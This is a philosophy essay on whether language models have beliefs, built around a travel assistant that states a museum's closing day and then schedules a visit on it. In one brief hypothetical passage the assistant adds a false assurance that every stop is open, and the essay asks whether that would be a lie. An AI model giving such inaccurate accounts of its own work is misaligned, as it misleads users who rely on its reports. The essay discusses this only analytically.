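# The use criterion for attributing beliefs to language models

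## When a model's statements and actions disagree

Under the use criterion, a proposed test for belief, a person, animal or machine believes a claim only if it tends to rely on that claim, where relevant, in drawing conclusions and choosing what to do. The test has become interesting for large language models because a model can answer a question correctly and then, when given a task, produce something that would make sense only if the answer were different.

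Suppose a user asks a travel assistant that runs on a language model whether a museum is open on Tuesdays, and the assistant says it isn't. The user then asks it to plan a three-day trip, Sunday to Tuesday, with a visit to the museum, and doesn't mention opening hours. The assistant schedules the visit for Tuesday morning, even though Sunday and Monday morning are both free.

Does the assistant believe that the museum is closed on Tuesdays? One could answer no, because its plan shows that it can produce the sentence without having the belief. One could answer that it partly believes it, because it has some of what normally goes with such a belief, but too little for a plain yes. Or one could answer yes, and say that the assistant failed to apply the belief, much as someone who knows that the shops shut at noon may still turn up at one o'clock.

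A model *states* P when it produces a sentence that means P, usually in reply to a direct question about whether P is true. It *uses* P when it relies on P to draw further conclusions or choose what to do, without anyone having asked about P. In the museum case, the model states P when asked but does not use it afterwards, acting as if P were false or unknown.

Whether a false statement by the assistant is a lie depends on what the assistant believes, since lying is usually understood as asserting what one believes to be false. Suppose the assistant adds a line under its plan saying that every stop is open on the day listed. That line may be a lie if the assistant believes the museum is closed that day, but it is a mistake if the assistant has no such belief. The question of belief also matters for training. Suppose the museum moves its closing day to Monday, and the developers retrain the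 assistant until it answers "Monday" every time. If it still sends visitors there on Mondays, it is unclear whether the retraining changed what it believes or only its answers.

### How a language model produces text, and how it acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a given sequence. Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. After "The museum is closed on", the token "Tuesdays" might get a high probability and "bananas" almost none. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred rounds. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

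Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, but that goal doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. It is also not the only goal, since developers then tune the model on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a device for picking next words can't believe anything. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't settle whether it has beliefs, so one has to examine the trained system to find out.

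The model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Training sets them, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. The text so far differs between conversations, and so do the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes that text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) applies to this the old distinction between standing beliefs and judgements that are active at a given moment. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. In a network, a belief of that sort would be in the weights, and an active judgement would be in the activations.

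In the museum case, the mismatch is odder if the user made both requests in one conversation, because the assistant's own sentence about Tuesdays was then part of the text from which it computed the plan. If the requests came in separate conversations, only the weights connect the reply with the plan, which raises the harder question of what information the weights contain.

Editing a model's weights can change some of its answers about a fact but not others. Chalmers describes work from 2022 in which Meng and colleagues located the part of GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so it seemed to use the new information beyond that one sentence. Yet it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called".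 A person who had come to believe the tower was in Rome would probably have named it.

Researchers can also examine the activations directly with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from them. In an example from Millière and Buckner, the property is grammatical number. Researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, and then test it on new sentences. They could try the same for the museum's closing day, reading the activations while the assistant writes its plan. Success would show that the information is present at that moment, but not that the plan depends on it, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

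To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected. The best-known demonstration involves a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on moves in the board game Othello. Their probes could read from the activations which squares held black or white tiles. Chalmers recounts that when researchers replaced the pattern for a black tile on a given square with the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. Othello is a simple domain, though, and probes for truth in general have fared much worse. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, which suggests that the probes had learned to detect something that only tends to accompany truth. Partly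 for such reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like, one of which is that the model uses it.

Chalmers observes that a pure language model acts mainly by producing utterances. Developers extend what a model can do by connecting it to other software. The model writes a short instruction in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and the surrounding program carries it out, for example by looking up a timetable or buying a ticket. The program then adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Plans, choices between options, and code that somebody will later run also count as actions here.

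The difference between stating a claim and using it depends on what the model's tokens respond to, not on whether they are words or actions, since the model produces tokens either way. The assistant's reply answered a question about Tuesdays, while its plan answered a request for which the closing day mattered but nobody had mentioned it. If the assistant had gone on to buy a Tuesday ticket, that would have been the same failure, though it would also have wasted money.

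### Four accounts of what a belief is

Evidence about a model's replies, plans and activations is relevant to its beliefs only given some view of what a belief is. Philosophers hold several such views, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the main ones.

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it does together with other states. If someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, the desire and the belief typically cause an intention to act. A belief also typically leads to an assertion when conditions favour speaking sincerely. The assistant's behaviour fits the role of a belief in assertion but not in action.

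Dispositionalists hold that to believe P is to be disposed to act, infer and react as someone who believes P typically would. For example, a believer tends to agree when somebody says P, show surprise if P turns out false, and rely on P when carrying out plans. This view can be seen as a form of functionalism that counts only a belief's effects, not its causes.

Under representationalism, believing P requires an internal state that carries the content P and plays the right role. Among other things, the state must be available for reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants, so a mere trace of P in the system is not enough.

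Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs an observer would attribute to it in the best explanation of its behaviour as rational, and that there need be no further fact about what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman named Heddy who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions form a pattern if we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming.

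These views overlap. Jerry Fodor was a functionalist who also thought that beliefs are internal representations, while Daniel Dennett combined functionalism with interpretationism. The views differ on whether a belief can exist without being used, and the museum case tests them on that point.

### Asking about belief without settling whether there is a mind

Many people will object to the word "belief" before they consider whether a model's statements and actions disagree. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar (2026)*, a satirical dialogue, a speaker wants to talk about the beliefs of models but never manages to. The speaker offers "probability distribution" instead, and someone doubts that the numbers will behave like real probabilities. "Belief-like representation" also meets resistance, and when the speaker tries "risk representations", someone objects that models don't feel things.

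Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" avoids most of this problem. In a talk titled *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people converse with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition from the paper of the same name as the talk. It says that a system has a quasi-belief that P if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P, given an appropriate scheme of interpretation. An interpretationist would offer the same wording as a theory of belief. Chalmers offers it only as a stipulation about a new term, so one can accept it and still deny that the system believes anything. One can then ask which beliefs fit a model's behaviour without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

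A drawback, as Chalmers himself points out, is that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. Congdon thinks the notion applies too widely to be much use, and adds that telling a model to play a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs at once, which to him looks more like prediction from context than a psychological state. This is a good reason not to infer a quasi-belief from a single reply. The objection is weaker when an observer looks at behaviour across many prompts, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer one hidden number from a model's outputs, treat it as the model's degree of belief (how probable it takes something to be, from 0 to 1), and test whether that number helps predict the model's responses to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and the predictions generally improve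 as models become more capable.

That result makes it reasonable to predict models by attributing beliefs to them, but it doesn't settle the museum case. An observer who had only the assistant's replies might put its degree of belief in the Tuesday closing at 0.95 and expect a plan that avoids Tuesday, so the actual plan would be a surprise. The observer could then lower the number, which would fit the replies less well, or keep it and attribute the mismatch to faulty planning. The three answers still disagree when they are put in terms of quasi-belief, which sets aside the question about minds.

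The statement and the action may belong to different quasi-believers. Chalmers holds that the quasi-agent a user talks to is tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and is neither the model in the abstract nor the hardware that runs it. If he is right and the user made the two requests in separate conversations, then one quasi-agent said that the museum was closed and another planned the visit, so neither contradicted itself. I don't think this solves the problem, because both quasi-agents drew on the same weights, and we still need to explain why the weights supplied the fact in one conversation and not in the other.

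The dispute over consciousness can be set aside here. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* notes that, with few exceptions, theories of belief have not required beliefs to come with conscious experience. One exception is Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, which counts dispositions to have experiences among those that make up a belief. Even on that view, a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer if it had the right dispositions in behaviour and thought. Consciousness also wouldn't distinguish the reply from the plan, since the same system produced both.

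The other dispute is about how a model's words get their meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the worry that a language model can't understand prompts about the external world if it takes in only text, with no perception and no feedback from moving about. Some philosophers reply, as Millière and Buckner explain, that words can refer to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to it, and that a model may join the chain by learning from human text. If this reply fails, the assistant has no beliefs about museums, and the answer to the question about Tuesdays is no. But the answer would also be no for a second assistant that says the same thing about Tuesdays and then books the museum for Sunday. The two assistants differ in a way that matters to anyone planning a trip, and the sceptic about meaning still needs a word for the difference.

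## What the use criterion requires

The use criterion sets a necessary condition for belief, not a sufficient one. One bad plan doesn't settle whether the museum assistant fails the test, because the criterion concerns what a system tends to do. The answer also depends on whether we are testing the whole assistant or some state inside the model, and on whether drawing conclusions counts for as much as making plans. Philosophers who have defended some form of the criterion disagree on these points.

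### Belief as readiness to act

Hacker's *Of the Ontology of Belief* divides the last two and a half centuries of philosophy of belief into three strands, which take belief to be a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. The use criterion comes from the work on dispositions. Someone who thinks belief is a mental state can also adopt it by holding that the state must have certain effects.

Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, argued in 1859 that readiness to act is the mark of belief. Engel (2005), in *Beliefs as disposition to act*, discusses Bain together with the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who called belief a mostly unconscious habit of mind that lasts for some time, until a surprise starts to break it up. Engel explains that Peirce thought this habit consists of possible behaviour, whether or not the occasion for it ever comes. Someone who believes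 the museum is closed on Tuesdays but never visits the city is still ready to avoid going on Tuesdays. By the same reasoning, we need to know what the assistant would do with other trips before we can say what it is ready to do.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took up Peirce's idea in the 1920s. In 1929 he described a belief as a "map by which we steer", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces to Peirce's claim that beliefs guide our actions. Ramsey told beliefs apart by their causes and effects. On his account, a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some nasty experiences believes that such caterpillars are poisonous, although it can't state anything. In creatures that talk, Ramsey thought, a belief also involves words and an attitude of assertion towards them. He didn't think feelings could measure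 how firmly somebody believes something, because he couldn't find any feeling in himself that grew as a belief became firmer. According to *The Next Swan*, an online essay on Ramsey, he instead took the degree of a belief to be the strength of the tendency to act on it.

Ramsey's treatment of general claims suits the museum case particularly well. His *General Propositions and Causality* describes laws of nature as rules that we use in judging, of the form "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". The claim that the museum is closed on Tuesdays isn't a law of nature, but it is general in the same way, since it covers Tuesdays that nobody has thought about yet. If we extend the account to it, believing the claim means being ready to treat any Tuesday that comes up as a closing day. When a Tuesday came up in the schedule, the assistant treated it like any other day, so it wasn't judging by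 the rule even though it could recite it.

Richard Braithwaite, who edited Ramsey's papers, summarized the idea in the early 1930s by saying that to believe P is to entertain P and be disposed to act as if P were true. The assistant entertained the claim about Tuesdays when the user asked about it, so only the disposition is in doubt. What counts as acting as if P were true depends on what the believer wants. A burglar might choose to break into the museum on a Tuesday because he believes it is closed that day.

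*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) quotes a longer list that the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in 1949. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, objects when others deny it and draws conclusions from it. That person also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. For Ryle, then, stating P is only part of believing it. A skater who announces that the ice is thin and then races across it fits some items on the list but not others.

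Ryle's list doesn't specify how many of its items are enough for a belief. The use criterion is compatible with Schwitzgebel's view that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, because using P involves many dispositions. Planning around the museum's closing day, warning a friend about it and working out how many days a week the museum opens are all uses of the same fact. A believer could lack any one of these dispositions, but it is much harder to see how a believer could lack nearly all of them.

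### A test for states inside the model

Decision theorists since Ramsey have worked out people's beliefs from their choices. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and might not care about it if it could. They also argued in 2024 that models do too little for their behaviour alone to reveal stable beliefs, though this argument is weaker now that assistants plan trips and buy tickets. Researchers still have access to a model's activations that they don't have to a person's thoughts. Herrmann and Levinstein propose to use this access to look for an internal state by which the model marks sentences as true or false, and they set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like.

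Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the state be mostly true on questions the model ought to know the answer to. A state that was usually wrong couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. The condition only works with settled facts, so "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't go into the test set. But on settled facts, many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. A probe may pick up one of these instead of truth, which would explain why truth probes have failed on negated sentences.

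Coherence requires that the readings fit together. The state should give the same reading for "the museum is closed on Tuesdays" and "on Tuesdays the museum isn't open", and it should also give readings for compound sentences, such as "the museum is closed on Tuesdays and free on Sundays". If the readings are degrees of belief, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. One can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Coherence alone is a weak condition, though, because a state could meet it by tracking what most Westerners believe instead of what is true.

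Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from museum hours to the sizes of numbers. If the model stored truth along the same dimension everywhere but flipped the direction for some subjects, those subjects would count as having a different code. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because it makes the state useful to people who want to read it. As weak evidence against uniformity, they mention that the direction separating true from false seems to differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities.

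The use criterion, as they define it, requires that the model "tend to use the identified representations in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. Their example is a prompt in which it is raining and the user, who wants to stay dry, can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true picks the umbrella. If someone shifted that representation towards false and the model then picked the newspaper, this would be evidence that the representation had been guiding its choice.

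The umbrella choice is a use of the fact in the sense that matters for the museum case, because nobody asked what umbrellas do. But this definition also covers any other output that the state helps to determine, including the answer to a direct question. One experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein cite as a test of use asks the model whether a statement is true. An internal state in the museum assistant could therefore pass such a test by producing the right reply about Tuesdays without affecting the plan. The phrase "in a role appropriate for belief" should exclude a state that does only this, but it doesn't specify how much more the state has to do.

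All four conditions come in degrees. The better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, and if no state meets them, Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that talk of belief would help much. A bad plan doesn't necessarily show a failure of use. The state might mark both "the museum is closed on Tuesdays" and "Tuesday is a good day for the museum" as true. A plan to visit on Tuesday would then follow from what the model had marked as true, and the failure would be one of coherence.

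### Representing something for a particular task

Herrmann and Levinstein compare their list with an earlier one in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

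Harding measures information with the standard formula I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations. Suppose that Z is whether the museum is open on the day under discussion, and that it is closed on half the days in the test. H(Z) is then one bit. If a probe can always tell open days from closed ones, no uncertainty remains, and the activations carry the full bit. Because the activations could carry this information without affecting the plans, Harding adds the condition about use. It requires that the system's performance get worse when somebody removes the information and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

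The condition about error lets a representation explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly calls "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The assistant's plan could have a similar cause. The state that guides its planning may mark Tuesday as an opening day, in which case the assistant is using a false representation rather than ignoring one. Herrmann and Levinstein think a separate condition for error is redundant, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves the condition out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

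The more important difference is that Harding's conditions are relative to a task. The same activations might represent the closing day when the task is answering questions but not when it is planning trips. Both verdicts would be correct, so the museum case would no longer seem puzzling. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should avoid such relativity. The objection seems even stronger for belief, because people who say that someone believes the museum is closed usually expect that person to rely on the belief in tasks the speakers haven't yet thought of. But Harding isn't offering a theory of belief, and describes the conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt.

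### A test for the whole system

Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal for language models does not depend on internal states. His version of dispositionalism counts conscious experiences, so *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* introduces the term "belief*" for systems that may lack such experiences. A system believes* P if it behaves in the right ways and its other dispositions, such as those to draw conclusions, can be described in terms of behaviour. He lists five conditions for a language model, two of which mention a further claim, Q, that P supports or implies.

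| Condition for believing* P | What it concerns | The museum assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It consistently outputs P, or similar text consistent with P, when someone asks about P directly | Stating | Meets it, as far as one reply can show |
| It frequently outputs P, or similar text consistent with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing, such as an answer about Q | Use | Falls short in the plan |
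| It rarely denies P, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs* | Stating and use | Falls short if it adds that every stop is open on the day listed |
| When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later | Use | Falls short, since it doesn't conclude that the visit should be on another day |
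| These dispositions stay fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P | How long the other four last | Unknown |

The third condition covers both stating and use because a denial can occur in either. The assistant might answer the user's question by denying that the museum is closed, or imply that it's open when describing the itinerary. The fourth allows for conclusions that the model doesn't write down, as when it works out that Tuesday is unsuitable and just schedules Sunday. The fifth has no counterpart among Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, which apply to a model at a given time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what stability to require, partly because a belief could change in training or within a single conversation, and the two may call for different standards.

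Schwitzgebel requires a model to state P "consistently" but to use it only "frequently" or "commonly". On this wording, an assistant that gave the wrong closing day in every fourth reply would be more likely to fail the criterion than one that overlooked the closing day in every fourth plan. The difference is reasonable if applying a fact is harder than repeating it, but the plans matter more to a traveller.

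Schwitzgebel tested the conditions on models in early 2025, and the results depended on the subject. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then counted along the row and reached cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought it was probably wrong to attribute a belief* about this to the model. But models gave stable answers about whether Paris is the capital of France and drew suitable conclusions. He draws no sharp line between such cases and suggests that an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

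### Where the verdict on the museum changes

Each version of the criterion has to specify whether it assesses a state inside the model or the assistant as a whole. Suppose that the assistant plans a hundred trips from Sunday to Tuesday and schedules the museum for Tuesday, when it is closed, in 20 of them. If it ignored the closing day and chose among the three days at random, the number would be about 33. Suppose also that the whole improvement is due to one state inside the model that tracks the closing day. That state affects the plans, so it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition to some degree. But the assistant still sends one visitor in five to the museum on the day it is closed, and someone who applied Schwitzgebel's conditions might well decide that the assistant doesn't believe* the museum is closed on Tuesday.

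The verdicts can also differ in the opposite direction, with the assistant as a whole passing on planning even if the model's own state has no effect on the final plan. The developers might add an ordinary program that compares each plan with a list of opening hours and moves any visit that falls on a closing day, so that nobody would be sent to the museum on a Tuesday. Schwitzgebel accepts this kind of consequence. He says that on purely behavioural views, a lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always reacted as a person with that belief would. He defends looking at the surface on the grounds that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude, and that their inner workings matter to us only as far as they support this. The argument is persuasive for a traveller with a finished plan, but less so for developers who want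 to know what the model will do once they remove the extra program.

The result also depends on which uses count. Suppose the user asks how many days a week the museum is open, and the assistant correctly says six. It has relied on the Tuesday closing to reach a conclusion, although nobody asked about Tuesdays. Then it schedules the visit for a Tuesday. The assistant passes if only conclusions count, but fails if only choices count, as with Ramsey's chicken. If both count, the result is mixed. Ryle's list includes both, which seems right for language models. As Schwitzgebel observes, if only bodily action counted, a model that produces only text could never believe anything. Counting only conclusions would ignore the scheduling mistake, which is what made us doubt that the assistant believes the museum is closed on Tuesdays.

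How often the system must use P is harder to settle. Requiring it to always use P is too strong, because believers can fail to act on a belief for many reasons. In an example of Schwitzgebel's, Joe believes that there's beer in his fridge but doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. He also wouldn't offer any if he had just blacked out. The assistant, too, could have a good reason for choosing Tuesday, if the user only wanted to photograph the building without a queue in front of it. People also forget things. Schwitzgebel can often confirm the surname of someone he knew at college when asked, but can't recall it unprompted. Such lapses are so common that a single one isn't enough to show that someone lacks a belief.

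"Has once used P" is too weak, because a single success may be luck. An assistant that had no information about closing days and picked one of the three days at random would avoid Tuesday two times out of three. The probability that it would avoid Tuesday on ten trips in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent, so ten good plans in a row are much stronger evidence than one. A single success can also depend on a particular wording, as it did with the edited GPT-J model and the Eiffel Tower.

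A workable standard lies somewhere between these two, and it has to compare the assistant's rate of success with what the system would do if it lacked the information. An assistant that avoids Tuesday in 70 plans out of 100 uses the closing day "frequently" by any ordinary count, but it does barely better than chance. The circumstances of the failures also matter. Schwitzgebel suggests asking how wide-ranging and how important the circumstances are in which a disposition fails to show. The 20 bad plans in the earlier example matter little if they all came from requests in which the user insisted on a Tuesday. But if they are scattered over ordinary requests, it becomes doubtful that the assistant has the general tendency the criterion requires.

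Finally, one has to decide whether use is part of belief or only evidence of it. Suppose the assistant always answers correctly when asked which day the museum is closed, but hardly ever takes the closing day into account across thousands of varied requests. If believing P largely consists in being disposed to use P, then the assistant doesn't fully believe that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, and no discovery about its activations could show otherwise. If use is only evidence, the assistant might still have the belief in some internal state that is prevented from affecting its plans. Failing the test would then make the belief less likely but not rule it out, so the criterion would no longer be a strict necessary condition.

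Schwitzgebel takes the first view, that once we know all of a person's dispositions, there is no further fact about what they really believe. Herrmann and Levinstein also treat use as part of what makes a state belief-like, but as only one of four parts. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, the Tuesday plan by itself is only evidence of a belief, because it is one piece of actual behaviour, and a disposition also covers what the assistant would have done if the user had asked for a different trip.

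## Whether a belief can exist without being used

Functionalists have an argument for treating use as part of what a belief is, and not merely as a sign of one:

1. What makes a state a belief, and not a wish, a supposition or a piece of stored text, is its causal role.
2. That role includes combining with other beliefs to produce conclusions, and with aims to produce actions.
3. So a state with no tendency to do either is not a belief.

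If the argument is sound, researchers who find the museum's closing day recorded inside the travel assistant have not necessarily found a belief, because the record might never affect what the assistant concludes or plans. Some critics reply that we can imagine creatures that believe things but never do anything. Others hold that a belief is an internal representation, which can be present even when nothing uses it.

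### What the causal role has to include

Content alone can't distinguish a belief from other states. A visitor can believe that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, hope so because she would rather go to the beach, or suppose so while comparing two itineraries. A leaflet with the opening hours has the same content, and nobody thinks the leaflet believes it. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) say that one mental representation can serve in a belief, a doubt or a desire, depending on how the thinker is related to it. They expect cognitive science to describe that relation by finding the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change beliefs. So even these opponents of dispositionalism identify beliefs by a causal role, though they leave it to psychologists to discover that role.

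It is easier to dispute what the role includes. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that rules out idle beliefs. On this definition, to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. But beliefs also have typical causes, such as reading the sign on the museum's door, and a state could have all the usual causes without having any of the usual effects.

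The conclusion therefore follows only if the effects are essential to the role, and a thing can often lack part of its typical role and still be that kind of thing. A heart that has never pumped is still a heart because its function is to pump. Similarly, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, "teleosemantic" theories of mental representation hold that a state represents something because a selective process, such as evolution or training, gave it that function. One could extend this to belief. Suppose a model marks thousands of facts as true in the same way and relies on nearly all of them, but through some quirk of training, its mark on the museum's closing day has never affected a conclusion or plan. It wouldn't be absurd to call that mark an idle belief.

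The only reason to call an unused mark a belief is that it resembles marks the model does use. If the model used none of them, they might equally track something that tends to accompany truth, rather than truth itself. So the functionalist argument supports requiring only that beliefs be states of a kind the system generally uses. The use criterion is stricter because it requires the system to use each belief.

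### Creatures that watch the weather

Galen Strawson attacked the link between belief and behaviour in *Mental Reality* (1994) with an imaginary species, the Weather Watchers. They are rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the local weather. They have sensations, hopes and beliefs about it, but their bodies can't do anything, and they have no dispositions to behave in any way.

A paralysed patient is in a different position. Suppose a woman who can neither move nor speak sees rain through the window and wants her visitor to stay dry. She would warn him if she could. Paralysis hides her dispositions without removing them, just as packing foam keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Schwitzgebel calls the absence of behaviour in such a case "excused" and thinks we would naturally attribute the belief anyway. He puts the Weather Watchers in the same group, but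 this seems to overlook a difference. The patient would act on her belief if she recovered, whereas a Weather Watcher has nothing to recover from. It would need a different kind of body to act, and the resulting creature's behaviour would tell us little about the original's dispositions.

If Weather Watchers are possible, then Stalnaker's definition is wrong, because they have beliefs that don't dispose them to act. The functionalist argument can still be right, because it rules out as beliefs only states that produce neither conclusions nor actions, and a Weather Watcher's beliefs combine to produce conclusions. A Weather Watcher that sees black clouds over the hills presumably expects rain, concludes that the ground will be muddy by evening and is surprised if the sun comes out.

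A real counterexample would need a belief that has no effects at all. Suppose a Weather Watcher is said to believe that it always rains on Thursdays, but on Wednesday evening it doesn't expect rain the next day, and a dry Thursday doesn't puzzle it. Strawson's defenders could say that it still feels convinced whenever it thinks about Thursdays. But if the feeling never leads it to expect rain, it is hard to see why this is a conviction about rain rather than a sentence that keeps coming to mind. Schwitzgebel, who counts conscious experiences as part of belief, discusses someone who feels passionately confident that P but, with no excuse, has no inclination to assert it or act on it. He thinks our intuitions about such a person would probably collapse or diverge.

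These cases give little support for attributing the belief to the museum assistant. Nothing stops it from writing "Sunday" where it wrote "Tuesday", so its failure to use the belief can't be explained the way the patient's can. A similar explanation would be available if the developers had installed a filter that changed "Sunday" to "Tuesday" in every finished plan, and they could check it by removing the filter. Anyone who attributes beliefs to Weather Watchers because they have conscious experience would also have to show that a language model has conscious experience.

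### The case for stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that to have a belief is to stand in the right relation to a structured representation. What that representation does within the mind may be only remotely connected with behaviour. This lets them distinguish failing to store a belief from failing to access it. On their account, Schwitzgebel still has the surname of his college acquaintance stored, since he can confirm it when asked. Access also comes in degrees, since a representation may be available to more or fewer mental systems, and in more or fewer circumstances. On this view, the assistant might have the closing day stored but fail to retrieve it when planning.

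They think psychologists can test claims about storage. All else being equal, someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets", because confirming the second takes an inference. They argue that if belief were only a pattern of dispositions, we would have no explanation of why people have this pattern rather than another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument from causation compares a disposition to avoid Tuesdays to the fragility of a glass. The glass doesn't break until something hits it, and the disposition needs a mental event to set it off. Dispositionalists could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If that is a brain state, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that nobody has found a type of brain state that goes with a given belief. If it is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has adopted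 their view. Dispositionalists could instead deny that beliefs cause anything, but then they would find it hard to explain inference, in which believing P and "if P then Q" causes someone to believe Q.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum next argue from an old experiment on sorting cards. People who were asked to pile up the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer errors than people who were asked to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the same cards belong in both piles. A representationalist would say that the two groups' beliefs about the task differ in structure, and that the belief with negations takes more processing. A dispositionalist can report that one belief goes with fast sorting and the other with slow sorting, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where those dispositions come from.

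They also cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants spent time turning knobs for no purpose, and the experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 had evidence that they had behaved badly. On this account, that evidence conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they unconsciously reasoned their way to believing that the task had been fun.

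The experiment is good evidence for beliefs that people don't report, but not for beliefs that have no effects. The participants' belief in their own goodness changed what they thought of the knobs, and psychologists inferred the belief from that change. Representationalists allow a belief to influence one process and not another, which is what they need to explain the museum case. A representation that influenced no process would puzzle them as much as it would puzzle functionalists, because it wouldn't stand in any of the relations that are supposed to make it a belief.

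### Superficialism and its defence

Schwitzgebel calls his dispositionalism a form of superficialism because, on this view, belief depends only on what a person does, feels and concludes, in actual or hypothetical circumstances. He compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her sociable, but being an extravert consists in being sociable, so a creature with a quite different brain could be just as extraverted.

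Schwitzgebel supports this with two cases. In the first, an alien with nothing like our internal architecture sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, refuses to buy any and thinks less of people who wear them. He expects most of us to say that the alien believes they are hideous. In the second, a creature has an architecture as close to ours as possible but doesn't mind plaid dungarees, has no urge to avoid them and won't agree when a friend calls them hideous. Nothing is masking its dispositions. It seems right to say that this creature doesn't find them hideous, whatever its architecture contains.

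A representationalist could answer that the second creature has the belief stored where nothing can retrieve it. But they would then have to explain what makes the stored item a belief about dungarees, or a belief at all, if it never functions as beliefs do. Schwitzgebel's position seems stronger here. His first case is less decisive, because an alien with robust dispositions of the right sort might have representations in an unfamiliar format.

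He also imagines that we kept "belief" for people with the usual architecture and used "schmelief" for those who act, feel and infer just as we do but are built differently. We would soon want a word that covered both, and we would use it more than either, especially for new acquaintances whose architecture we don't know. He thinks "belief" had this broader meaning, or should have had it, all along. That seems right for everyday life but is less obvious for science, where grouping things by how they work can be more useful than grouping them by what they do.

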